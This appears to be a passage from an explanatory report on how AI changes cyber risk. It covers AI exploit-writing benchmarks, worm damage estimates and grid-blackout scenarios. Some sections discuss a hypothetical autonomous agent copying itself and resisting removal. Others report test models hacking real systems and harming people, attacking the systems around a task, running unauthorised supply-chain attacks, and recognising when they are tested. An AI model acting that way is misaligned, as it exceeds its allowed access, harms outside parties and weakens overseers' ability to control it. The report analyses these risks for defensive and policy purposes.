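The danger grows if an agent can copy itself. It could spread parts of its model over many computers and replace any parts that defenders removed. Unlike a missile or drone, which runs out of fuel or ammunition, the agent could continue as long as it found computers to run on. Defenders might never be sure they had removed every copy.

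Such an agent would undermine deterrence, although Dubber and Lazar don't make this argument. Threatening a government with retaliation works only if the government can call off the attack. If its agent no longer takes orders, retaliation would punish the government without protecting the power supply. Victims might also be unable to tell a deliberate attack from an accident.

Another weakness of a dead hand as a deterrent is that enemies have to know about it to fear it, but revealing how it works helps them block it. Bahrami and colleagues think AI could constantly find new ways into enemy systems, so that a state could advertise its general ability without giving away any particular method. This would still deter enemies only if they believed the state had that ability.

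Dubber and Lazar answer the objection that autonomous agents would be too fragile by noting that WannaCry and NotPetya spread around the world although they could not adapt. Crude software can therefore do great economic damage, but neither worm had to run a large AI model on hijacked computers. Dubber and Lazar also note that thieves have copied hundreds of gigabytes from companies without being detected promptly, so a model might escape notice despite its size. But running a model for months is harder to hide than copying it once, because the owners of powerful computers may notice the lost capacity and higher electricity use. Dubber and Lazar accept that running a model across scattered machines would be slow, but they expect engineers to overcome this within a few years.

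They found no public evidence in 2025 that any state had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. In the spying campaign that Anthropic reported that year, people still chose the targets and approved the main steps. Loss of control became easier to imagine in 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all found that models they were testing had hacked real systems, according to the Washington Free Beacon. In Anthropic's cases, the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. These models caused harm outside the test, but that is far from copying themselves across the world and resisting removal.

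An agent that did escape would still face many of the practical obstacles that have limited human hackers. It would need a way to reach the equipment and enough knowledge of each plant to do lasting damage, and workers could still disconnect a pump and run it by hand. But it could keep trying after a government would have stopped, so the loss of human restraint is more worrying than any single attack recorded so far.

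## What has AI changed for attackers and defenders?

In the spring of 2026, AI models became good at writing exploits as well as finding flaws. By December, the strongest models could break into a well-defended test network without human help, typically for less than $200. Defenders use the same models to find and fix flaws, but many users take months to install the fixes. AI has therefore probably raised the risk of serious attacks for now, even if it later makes software safer.

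### The jump in spring 2026

Early in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at finding software flaws than at exploiting them. In two weeks it found 22 in the Firefox browser, 14 of them serious (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*). But when Anthropic had it write exploits for flaws it had found, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini, Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a new model, Claude Mythos, it produced 181 working exploits (2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*).

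The 181 are successful attempts, not separate flaws. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already patched the flaws, and Halstead and Righetti note that the test setup for Opus lacked some of a normal browser's defences. The comparison is good evidence of a jump in skill, but it doesn't show that Mythos could have broken into an up-to-date browser in 181 ways.

In other tests, on current software, Mythos found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up several dozen other findings. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete working exploit by morning.

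Even so, none of the exploits Anthropic described met all four tests of an elite exploit. The closest gave an attacker full remote control of FreeBSD servers without any action by the victim, but FreeBSD runs on far fewer than 10 million systems. Eight others gave an attacker the highest privileges on Windows, but only if the attacker could already run code on the machine. Halstead and Righetti add that Anthropic's results came from expert teams with very large computing budgets. The engineers' overnight success suggests expertise may matter less than Halstead and Righetti assume, though the engineers had unrestricted access to the model.

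Anthropic first gave access to Mythos to roughly 150 vetted organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix important software before others had similar models. The public got Fable instead, a version with strong safeguards against hacking. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most worried by Mythos's ability to combine flaws into complete attacks.

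### What later models can do

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon caught up with Mythos. On the hardest tasks in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI also tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete alone. Its estimate of how long this length takes to double fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* That raises the implied growth from nearly threefold a year to nearly sixfold. Mythos and GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends.

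In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 could not carry out complete attacks on well-protected targets by itself. Less than two months later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave its next model, GPT-6 Astra, its highest rating for hacking ability, "Critical". A model earns this rating if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

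AISI has since found strong evidence of the second ability. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately included way in. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline is the time of the fastest run. Both costs are within the $1,000 budget of a hobbyist on the five-step scale of attackers. However, a hobbyist would not normally have access to the version that AISI tested, which had its safeguards against hacking switched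 off.

The test also made the attack easier in some ways. The network had automated defences but no security staff watching it, and a setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left less to search but also fewer ways in. The result shows that a model can plan and complete a long attack, but not that it could stay hidden in a real company or do lasting damage there.

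None of the later exploits that OpenAI and its testers have described is clearly elite either. GPT-6 Astra built a complete attack on a well-protected browser, but the browser had to open a prepared page. It also found a way to run code on a widely used database system, though only with the database program's own privileges. This is weak evidence that the models can't write an elite exploit, because the testers weren't looking for one and they withhold details of unpatched flaws.

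### Where people and access still limit attacks

The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI on real products as well as on simulated attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real products, "easy" | 14% | 63% |
| Real products, "medium" | 15% | 30% |
| Real products, "hard" | 17% | 39% |
| Real products, "elite" | 0% | 0% |
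| Attacks with many stages | 27% | 59% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

"Elite" here is Irregular's label for its hardest challenges and is unrelated to elite exploits. Both models did better on "hard" challenges than on "medium" ones, so the labels are a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for AI.

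Irregular concluded that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, but OpenAI says its own experts saw the model break a hardened browser and operating system. Irregular and OpenAI used different targets, and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. The most likely explanation is that the best models can defeat some strong defences, but not yet reliably.

AI has most sped up the technical stages in the middle of an attack, from finding a flaw to writing the exploit and moving through a network. The ability to avoid detection barely improved between the two models, which matters less to a thief who needs an hour than to a spy who wants to stay for years. But the Russian spies who had AI rebuild their malware show that patient attackers can already get useful help with avoiding detection too.

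The first and last stages of an attack depend more on people. In the best-documented spying campaigns, people chose the targets, and criminals who steal money still have to collect and launder it. Physical sabotage requires knowledge of the particular plant, which a better exploit doesn't provide. Attacking many organisations at once also takes coordination, which none of these tests measured.

### Who can get these abilities

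OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public with safeguards and gave vetted defenders fuller access in stages. On the company's own set of attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, it refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves room for a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten times would succeed more often than not:

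1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

The true chance may be much lower, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI also screens requests and puts tighter limits on suspicious accounts. But according to the GPT-6.2 safety report, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), resistance to such tricks had got worse in testing, and OpenAI adjusted what the models refuse.

Safeguards can also hinder defenders, because a request to test a company's network looks much the same whether it comes from the company's own staff or an attacker. OpenAI acknowledges in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* that its filters can block legitimate defensive work, so its Daybreak programme removes some of them for approved users.

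None of this applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. AISI found that two recent Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If the four-to-seven-month gap had applied to Mythos, an open-weight equivalent would have appeared between August and November 2026. But AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the jump that Mythos made.

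That jump matters because restricting access only delays attackers. Halstead and Righetti think it is hard to rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos would let many moderately skilled hackers write elite exploits. They also report that several experts in their survey worried about capable attackers stealing a closed model and selling its exploits as a service.

### Accidents during tests

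AI models hacked real systems during tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, though nobody intended them to. OpenAI's agents broke into another organisation's systems during a test of exploit writing. OpenAI calls this the Hugging Face incident, after a platform for sharing AI models. It paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its security.

AISI also had an accident during testing. It had given agents internet access so they would have the same tools as a real attacker, and in a small number of runs they "took sustained action against real people", according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI stopped its riskiest tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring runs as they happened. It resumed most testing around the end of September.

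These cases are weak evidence of how often such accidents happen in ordinary use, because the testers had asked the models to hack something and had often removed safeguards. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented its incident. The published accounts describe break-ins and other unauthorised actions, but no losses close to those from NotPetya. An accident could cost far more if an agent released code that spread by itself.

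It is unclear whether newer models are safer in this respect. OpenAI built a test that tempted models to attack the systems around a task instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. But in September AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on, more often in AISI's simulations than earlier OpenAI models did. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, according to the safety report that Mowshowitz quotes, so its good behaviour in a test may be weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

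### Why patches arrive late

A patch protects only the people who install it, and attackers can use it to find the flaw. Microsoft had fixed the flaw behind WannaCry about two months before the worm struck. Writing an exploit for a newly patched flaw used to take days or weeks. Halstead and Righetti report that Mythos wrote basic exploits for 18 of 21 flaws in the core of Windows that became public over two months, and that it finished the first 31 minutes after the patch came out.

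Users are much slower. Data from 2008 to 2014 suggest that it took about 100 days for half of them to install a patch. Halstead and Righetti found no good recent figures, but automatic updates have probably shortened the delay for browsers and phones.

How much an attacker gains from speed depends on this delay. The table shows the share of users still exposed when an exploit is ready, assuming a fixed fraction of the remaining users install the patch each day.

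| Time for half of users to patch | Exploit ready after 1 day | Exploit ready after 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 99% | 91% |
| 7 days | 91% | 25% |

If users patch slowly, nearly all of them are still exposed to an attacker who needs two weeks to write an exploit, so faster exploits make little difference. In that case, AI's effect depends on how many more people it enables to write exploits. Faster exploits are a greater threat to organisations that patch within days, because patching quickly used to protect them.

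Software makers also need time to fix flaws. When Carlini and colleagues wrote in April, makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the possible flaws Mythos had found. One reason is that people check the most serious reports before Anthropic sends them, to avoid flooding small volunteer teams with false alarms. Contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports they had reviewed, so some of this checking may become unnecessary.

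Anthropic allows up to 135 days between reporting a flaw and publishing the details. If a maker took all of that time and half of its users took another 100 days, half would still be exposed nearly eight months after the report:

135 + 100 = 235 days

### What early access has achieved

Mozilla has had the clearest success. With early access to Mythos, it fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox in April, compared with the 22 that Opus 4.6 had found earlier in the year. Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that critics were unconvinced because Mozilla's security notice credited Claude with only three entries. The two numbers don't necessarily conflict, since one entry can cover many bugs, but many of the 271 may have been of little use to an attacker.

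Firefox is also a favourable case because Mozilla has a skilled security team and can send updates straight to users. A hospital with old scanners, or a water company whose pump controllers still have their default passwords, can't benefit from Mythos in the same way.

Before Mythos existed, Halstead and Righetti asked experts and forecasters about giving vetted defenders a four-month head start before an open-weight release. The median respondent thought this would reduce the risk from worms, but several doubted that four months was enough. The old patching data support them. Even if makers released every patch on the first day, about 44% of users would still lack it after four months:

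0.5^(120 ÷ 100) ≈ 44%

### Who gains in the end?

Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, after a transition that "may be tumultuous". They cite the precedent of fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Security experts once feared that fuzzers would mainly help attackers. Attackers did use them, but fuzzers became a standard way for developers to find flaws first.

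The comparison with fuzzers is encouraging but imperfect. A fuzzer finds a crash, but turning that crash into an exploit takes rare skills. The new models can both find the crash and write the exploit, which removes an obstacle that kept most people from using what fuzzers found.

A better argument for defenders is that they can check software before its release and remove flaws before attackers can exploit them. Apple and Google release a new operating system about once a year, so Halstead and Righetti think defenders could start to benefit 6 to 12 months after they get capable AI tools. Counting from the release of Mythos to its first users, that would be between October 2026 and April 2027. Halstead and Righetti expect attackers to have the advantage for roughly the first three months, when AI speeds up the development of both exploits and patches but does little to make users install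 the patches.

This timetable assumes that defenders eventually run out of serious flaws to fix. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra discovered and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, so software that one model has checked may not be safe from the next. Each big improvement in models could start another risky period. Staged access helps if defenders always have the stronger model, because they can fix most of what attackers' weaker models would find. Defenders lose much of that advantage if attackers get equally good models through theft or open-weight releases.

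Old equipment is the biggest exception to the optimistic case. Industrial controllers can stay in use for decades, and their owners may be unable to update them without stopping production. These systems could remain at risk until their owners replace them or disconnect them from the internet.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The NCSC advised on the design of the network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into in all 12 attempts. AISI had expected that network to remain a challenge for much longer.

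## How much damage could an AI-enabled worm do?

Halstead and Righetti think a worm released today could do $10 billion to $150 billion of damage. They estimate that if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write elite exploits, the expected loss from worms would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The damage range is fairly well supported. The yearly figure is less well supported, because it depends on a small survey and on guesses about who would want to launch a worm.

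### Why worms that damage data

The estimates cover only worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data on many computers, as WannaCry and NotPetya did. Worms that merely clog networks tend to do less lasting harm.

Many people would probably launch such a worm if they could. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers released one worm after another. ILOVEYOU, which infected about 50 million computers, took roughly two person-weeks to write. About a quarter of the 17 major worms since 1998 were clearly meant to make money, and another quarter may have been meant to cause widespread destruction. A few hackers apparently just wanted to prove their skill.

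Microsoft and other companies then made worms much harder to spread. They filtered email better, and a change to Windows XP's update settings in 2004 raised the share of up-to-date users from 5% to 90%. WannaCry and NotPetya are the only major worms since 2009, and states launched both.

Halstead and Righetti argue that an elite exploit is the one scarce ingredient most attackers now lack. EternalBlue, the leaked exploit that both worms used, reportedly took the National Security Agency nearly a year to develop. Halstead and Righetti estimate that an elite exploit costs $100,000 to $1 million to develop, and brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for one. Ready-made ransomware sells for about $1,000.

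The timing also supports this argument, since both worms appeared within eleven weeks of the leak. Russia could probably have written an elite exploit itself but may have preferred to save its own for spying. That would still mean such exploits were too valuable for a major state to waste.

Turning exploits into a damaging worm isn't trivial, however. Anyone could download the leaked exploits, yet no lone hacker used them to make anything as damaging as WannaCry before most users had patched. North Korea's hackers did, but their code was full of errors. An AI model that could only write exploits would therefore add less risk than one that could also do the rest of the programming. But a model that good at writing exploits would probably be good at the other programming too.

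A worm might also succeed without an elite exploit by combining weaker ones, relying on people to open something, or changing its methods as it spreads. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a prototype adaptive worm that researchers built in an isolated virtual environment. David Lie, who gave feedback on the paper, told Scientific American that this worm can learn, while older ones could only follow their designer's instructions. It doesn't rely on a single weakness, so patching one flaw would not stop it. Halstead and Righetti leave out adaptive worms, so their estimates could miss a danger that arrives before elite exploits become common. But a laboratory test can't show how far such a worm would get against real companies' defences.

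### Worst-case versions of the 2017 worms

WannaCry and NotPetya could both have done far more damage. A researcher stopped most of WannaCry's encryption within hours, NotPetya spread only within organisations' networks, and a patch already existed for a vulnerability that both worms exploited.

The number of computers infected with WannaCry was doubling about every 1.2 hours before the researcher stepped in. The table extrapolates from that growth rate, assuming that nobody had patched and that each infection cost about $8,700.

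| Extra hours of spread | Infected computers | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (actual) | 230,000 | $2 billion |
| 2 | 737,000 | $6 billion |
| 6 | 8 million | $66 billion |
| 8 | 24 million | $210 billion |
| 10 | 78 million | $674 billion |
| 12 | 248 million | $2.2 trillion |
| 13 | 444 million | $3.9 trillion |

The bottom rows aren't credible. The last row shows more infections than the roughly 400 million computers WannaCry could have infected. Growth would have slowed well before that point, as the worm kept reaching computers it had already infected and defenders disconnected others. Damage would also grow more slowly than infections. A company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have to stop work, so losing the rest would add much less damage.

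A different approach starts with the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that NotPetya cost his country 0.5% of its yearly output. The same share of the world economy would be:

0.005 × $81.7 trillion ≈ $408 billion

This is no more reliable than the minister's figure. Another estimate starts with the 5% or so of Ukraine's computers that NotPetya reportedly left beyond repair. If a worm destroyed the same share of the world's 2 billion computers and each cost $500 to replace, the bill would be:

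0.05 × 2 billion × $500 = $50 billion

Halstead and Righetti give $25 billion for this calculation, but their inputs produce $50 billion. Both figures understate the total damage because they leave out lost work.

Insurers had already studied a similar disaster. Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Bashe attack* (2019), a stress test produced with Lloyd's of London and several other firms, imagines ransomware that arrives by email. Once one employee opens it, it spreads through the company's network and sends itself to everyone in the infected computers' address books. The study has three versions:

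| | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's devices running software the worm can attack | 43% | 97% | 97% |
| Companies infected | 250,000 | 501,000 | 613,000 |
| Computers encrypted | 30 million | about 60 million | about 73 million |
| Deletes backups | No | No | Yes |
| Direct loss | $59 billion | $110 billion | $133 billion |
| Indirect loss | $26 billion | $49 billion | $60 billion |
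| Total | $85 billion | $159 billion | $193 billion |

Halstead and Righetti inferred the figures of 60 million and 73 million computers from the number of companies. In *Global ransomware attack could cost businesses almost $200bn, new study finds*, Lloyd's pairs the $193 billion loss with the 30 million computers infected in the smallest version, which makes each infection look more than twice as costly as it is in the study.

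Ransom is a minor part of the loss. In the smallest version, victims pay the criminals about $1 billion and lose $50 billion in productivity and consumption. Insurers would pay only $10 billion to $27 billion (Insurance Journal, 2019), so most of the loss would be uninsured.

The study estimates a cost of about $2,600 to $2,800 per computer, far below the roughly $17,000 estimated for NotPetya. The study doesn't fully explain how it calculated lost revenue, so it is hard to tell which figure is closer to the truth. It may underestimate how far a worm would spread. It assumes that in most industries the worm infects 10% to 20% of an affected company's computers, but NotPetya infected 90% of those at one Ukrainian bank, and WannaCry infected 90% of those at the telecoms company Telefónica. A worm with an elite exploit also wouldn't need anyone to open an email.

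Halstead and Righetti conclude that worst-case versions of the 2017 worms would have caused damage on the order of $100 billion. They doubt estimates above $100 billion because damage doesn't rise in proportion to infections, and they find estimates above $200 billion even less plausible because defenders would have reacted.

A rough check supports them. At $2,600 per computer, $100 billion of damage requires about 38 million infections:

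$100 billion ÷ $2,600 ≈ 38 million

WannaCry would have reached that number after about nine more hours of unchecked growth. Only a tenth of the vulnerable computers would have been infected by then, so the estimate doesn't assume that the worm reaches nearly all of them. If each infection cost $8,700 instead, the same spread would do more than $300 billion of damage, so $100 billion is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

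### What a worm could do today

Computers are better protected than they were in 2017. Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 users whose computers WannaCry had infected. Modern security software looks for unusual behaviour as well as known malware, so a computer that suddenly contacts thousands of others may set off an alarm. A worm would need to be more complex than WannaCry or NotPetya to get past these defences.

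Halstead and Righetti therefore treat the worst cases for 2017 as near the upper end of what is feasible now. They use about $150 billion, from the insurers' scenarios, as a rough upper limit and $10 billion as a rough lower limit. AI could make damage in the upper part of this range more likely by helping attackers avoid coding errors like those in WannaCry and find flaws that have no patch. Nobody outside the intelligence services knows how well today's defences would hold against the best attackers.

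The report's lower limit is $10 billion in the chapter on damage but $1 billion in the chapter on the risk model. This difference matters because the expected loss depends on the whole range, not only the worst case.

### How the risk model works

For each of the five threat actor levels, the model multiplies the probability that attackers at that level could launch a worm, the probability that at least one of them would want to, and the damage it would do. It counts only the first major worm in a year, because that attack might prompt better defences or inspire imitators.

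Halstead and Righetti made their own estimates and surveyed cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Each cell below gives Halstead and Righetti's median, then the experts', then the superforecasters'.

| Level | At least one is willing | Can develop elite exploits | Can do the rest of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA1 | 99% / 90% / 99% | 0% / 0% / 0% | 1% / 0% / 1% |
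| TA2 | 85% / 85% / 99% | 0.1% / 0% / 0.5% | 8% / 0% / 7% |
| TA3 | 4% / 60% / 90% | 6% / 1% / 25% | 33% / 5% / 50% |
| TA4 | 4% / 57% / 18% | 33% / 27% / 70% | 100% / 55% / 95% |
| TA5 | 3% / 35% / 5% | 95% / 94% / 95% | 100% / 98% / 99% |

All three groups think the attackers most likely to want a worm are the least able to make one. Individual hackers are numerous and some are reckless, but almost none can write an elite exploit. The strongest states can, but a worm might spread back to them and would use up an exploit they could keep for spying.

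The report's own medians show how the calculation works. For the two highest levels, the chance of an attack in a year is:

TA4: 0.33 × 1.00 × 0.04 ≈ 1.3%

TA5: 0.95 × 1.00 × 0.03 ≈ 2.9%

The lower levels add less than 0.1% between them. The chance of at least one attack is 1 minus the chance that nobody attacks:

1 − (0.987 × 0.971 × 0.999) ≈ 4%

If the worm did $40 billion of damage, the expected loss would be about $1.6 billion a year. Forty billion is the middle of the range from $10 billion to $150 billion in the sense that it is about four times the bottom and a quarter of the top. With a lower limit of $1 billion the middle would be $12 billion, and the expected loss only about $0.5 billion. (The published model draws many random values from each range, so its results differ somewhat from this sketch.)

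The same calculation gives a yearly chance of about 26% with the superforecasters' medians and 38% with the experts'. Both figures look too high. Two such worms struck between 2009 and 2025, a rate of about 13% a year, and both came in 2017. The chance of going the next eight years without another would have been 2% at a yearly chance of 38%, 9% at 26%, and 72% at 4%. The experts' medians for these questions also come from just four people.

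### What changes if AI can write elite exploits

Halstead and Righetti then imagine that a study at the end of 2025 finds that access to the best models lets 25% of TA2 hackers find flaws and write elite exploits within three months of full-time work. They call this "Elite Exploit Uplift". They also assume that anyone can download the model and that it has no safeguards.

When they re-estimated each level's abilities under these conditions, the expected damage from the first worm rose by roughly $1–10 billion a year. The three groups disagreed widely about which attackers would be responsible.

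The model may understate the danger from individual hackers because of how it treats their numbers. With the report's medians, and a 25% chance of having the exploit, TA2 hackers would launch a worm with a probability of:

0.25 × 0.08 × 0.85 = 1.7%

This assumes that all TA2 hackers are equally capable, so that either all of them can do it or none can. But there are tens of thousands of them. Suppose that 100 were willing and that each had an independent 2% chance of having both the exploit and the other skills:

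1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

That is too pessimistic, because the chances aren't independent. If the remaining work is too hard for one professional hacker, it is probably too hard for most. The truth could be anywhere between the two results. Halstead and Righetti say the model should perhaps have included the number of attackers separately.

### What the experts and forecasters expected

Survey respondents also estimated the risk in 2026 directly, so these estimates don't depend on the model. The "before" figures assume no further progress in AI, and the "after" figures assume Elite Exploit Uplift.

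| Median answer | Experts, before | Experts, after | Superforecasters, before | Superforecasters, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm that does at least $10 billion of damage | about 12% | 41% | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected loss from all data-damaging worms | $15 billion | $67 billion | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The experts' estimate of the probability of a $10 billion worm rises 3.5-fold, and the superforecasters' estimate triples. Respondents explained that lacking the exploit was the main thing holding back TA2 hackers, who are numerous and less restrained than states. Some added that a less skilled attacker might aim the worm badly and cause enormous damage by accident.

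Halstead and Righetti find the "before" figures for expected losses implausible, because worms of this kind cost only about $1 billion a year on average from 2009 to 2025. The same respondents' answers about probability also imply much lower baselines, about $2.4 billion for the experts and $1 billion for the superforecasters.

Part of the gap probably comes from tiny probabilities of enormous losses. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance that worms would do between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in 2026, even without better AI. That answer alone adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected loss:

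0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

But the analysis of worst cases gives little reason to expect even $200 billion in damage. People find it hard to tell a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-a-hundred-thousand chance, and here that difference changes the expected damage by billions of dollars a year.

The relative increases agree better than the totals do. Across the direct questions, the risk grows by a factor of roughly three to five. Applied to the historical average of $1 billion a year, that would add $2 billion to $4 billion a year, well within the model's range. This is probably the most useful number from the survey, though it carries over any error in the historical average, which is based on just two attacks.

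### How much weight the survey can bear

Halstead and Righetti ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute and call it a pilot. They invited 33 people. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and 8 experts responded, although 2 of the experts answered only a shorter version. In December and January, 13 superforecasters but only 4 experts responded. With so few experts, one or two different answers could change their median a lot.

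The experts were people the researchers could easily reach, and some had commented on drafts of the report. All respondents received a 16-page version of it without its estimates. They could not discuss their answers with one another. Many questions concerned a hypothetical study, so nobody can ever score those forecasts.

The agreement between the groups is weaker evidence than it seems, because everyone had read the same background material. Halstead and Righetti also moved their own estimates towards the survey's answers where evidence about attackers' abilities was thin. This was a sensible way to use the survey, but it means that neither set of estimates can be used to confirm the other.

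In the report's summary, the median expert expected AI to reach the threshold, Elite Exploit Uplift, in 2031 and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. In the main text, the dates are 2032 and 2030. Both pairs of forecasts predate Claude Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now consider them conservative. They don't think AI has passed their test, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was publicly available when they wrote.

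The "before" estimates are more out of date than the estimates of what would happen after AI passed the test, which already assume the ability that surprised the forecasters. The "before" estimates describe a world in which AI stopped improving in 2025, so they no longer measure the risk people would face if AI stopped improving now.

The model also doesn't account for AI's help to defenders. If attackers had the advantage for only the first three months after an AI model's release, and the risk was spread evenly over the year, the increase would be about a quarter as large, or $0.25 billion to $2.5 billion. Many TA2 hackers would need all three months to write an exploit, so they might finish just as the advantage was ending. But the danger could last much longer if defenders failed to find the same flaws as attackers.

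### Safeguards and early access

The survey also asked about two policies more cautious than unrestricted release. Under one, the developer keeps the model on its own servers, trains it to refuse hacking requests and tries to block tricks for getting around the refusals. Under the other, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three vetted groups that look for security flaws get the unrestricted model four months before everyone else.

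The median expert and the median superforecaster thought each policy would reduce the risk of a $10 billion worm compared with unrestricted release. Forecasters disagreed widely about how much, and some expected little effect.

Respondents thought that refusals would mainly stop less skilled attackers and that sophisticated groups would get past them. Keeping the model on the developer's servers would help the company notice suspicious behaviour. But many respondents feared that capable attackers would steal the model and sell its exploits. Individual hackers could then buy those exploits even if a safeguard stopped them from using the model directly.

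Some respondents doubted that defenders could fix enough flaws in four months. They also argued that releasing the model to everyone afterwards would undo much of the benefit, because attackers could keep using it for years. A longer head start would give defenders more time, but attackers could still use the model once it was released.

How much safeguards help also depends on where the risk comes from. If the main danger is thousands of newly capable TA2 hackers, even imperfect refusals could prevent many attempts. But the experts' medians suggest that most of the risk before any AI uplift comes from the strongest states, which can already write elite exploits without a chatbot's help.

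## Could AI enable a cyberattack that blacks out much of a country?

An AI-enabled cyberattack probably couldn't black out much of a country yet, unless a major state launched it. In GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (July 2026), Matthew van der Merwe estimates that a grid attack would do $100 billion of damage only if about 100 million people lost power for about a week. The cost of a 2003 blackout suggests this is roughly right. Attackers would have to hit dozens or hundreds of targets at once, and nobody has publicly shown that AI agents can do that.

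### How a grid fails and recovers

Power stations have to generate almost exactly as much electricity as customers are using at each moment. If demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls below its normal level, which is 60 cycles a second in North America and 50 in Europe. Operators correct small changes all day and keep reserves in case a big power station fails. Britain's grid can suddenly lose 1,320 megawatts (MW) and keep its frequency within legal limits, according to Help Net Security's *A battery storage cyberattack would look exactly like a badly tuned controller*.

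A bigger shock can start a cascade. Protective relays disconnect generators and power lines when conditions could damage them. Each disconnection protects one piece of equipment but puts more strain on the rest, so more relays trip. *Cyber Attacks on Power Grids* (Rajkumar, Ştefanov and colleagues) traces cascades to several rare events that happen together, so large grids seldom collapse by accident, but an attacker could make those events coincide. *Quantifying Improbability* (Lee, Moskowitz and Pinelis, 2018) explains that the mainland United States has three large grids and that a disturbance can spread across an entire grid.

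After a cascading failure, most of the equipment still works because the relays protected it. Engineers restart the power stations and reconnect customers a block at a time. In August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, and most had it back within 48 hours.

Large transformers damaged in an attack can take years to replace, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Customers can get power back sooner if the remaining equipment can meet demand.

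### What a $100 billion blackout would take

Van der Merwe describes such a blackout as four orders of magnitude, or about 10,000 times, more disruptive than any cyberattack on a grid so far. The 2015 attack in Ukraine, which cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours, provides a check:

100 million people × 168 hours = 16.8 billion person-hours

225,000 customers × 6 hours = 1.35 million customer-hours

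16.8 billion ÷ 1.35 million ≈ 12,000

The claim holds up. One customer can be a household of several people, which would lower the ratio, but some customers got their power back in less than six hours, which would raise it.

The cost estimate is also reasonable. A loss of $100 billion comes to about $143 per person per day:

$100 billion ÷ (100 million × 7 days) ≈ $143

Lee and colleagues cite an estimate of $7 billion for the 2003 blackout. If people went without power for one day on average, that was $140 per person per day, or about $250 in today's prices. At that rate, a blackout affecting 100 million people would cost $100 billion after four days. If the average in 2003 was two days, reaching that cost would take eight days.

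However, the cost per day can vary a lot. New York's 1977 blackout lasted 25 hours, and up to 80% of the damage came from civil unrest, as Johansmeyer (2025) notes in *Lights Out*. The city's 1965 blackout caused no unrest. A week without heating in a cold winter could also cost far more per day than the summer blackout of 2003.

### The Lloyd's scenario

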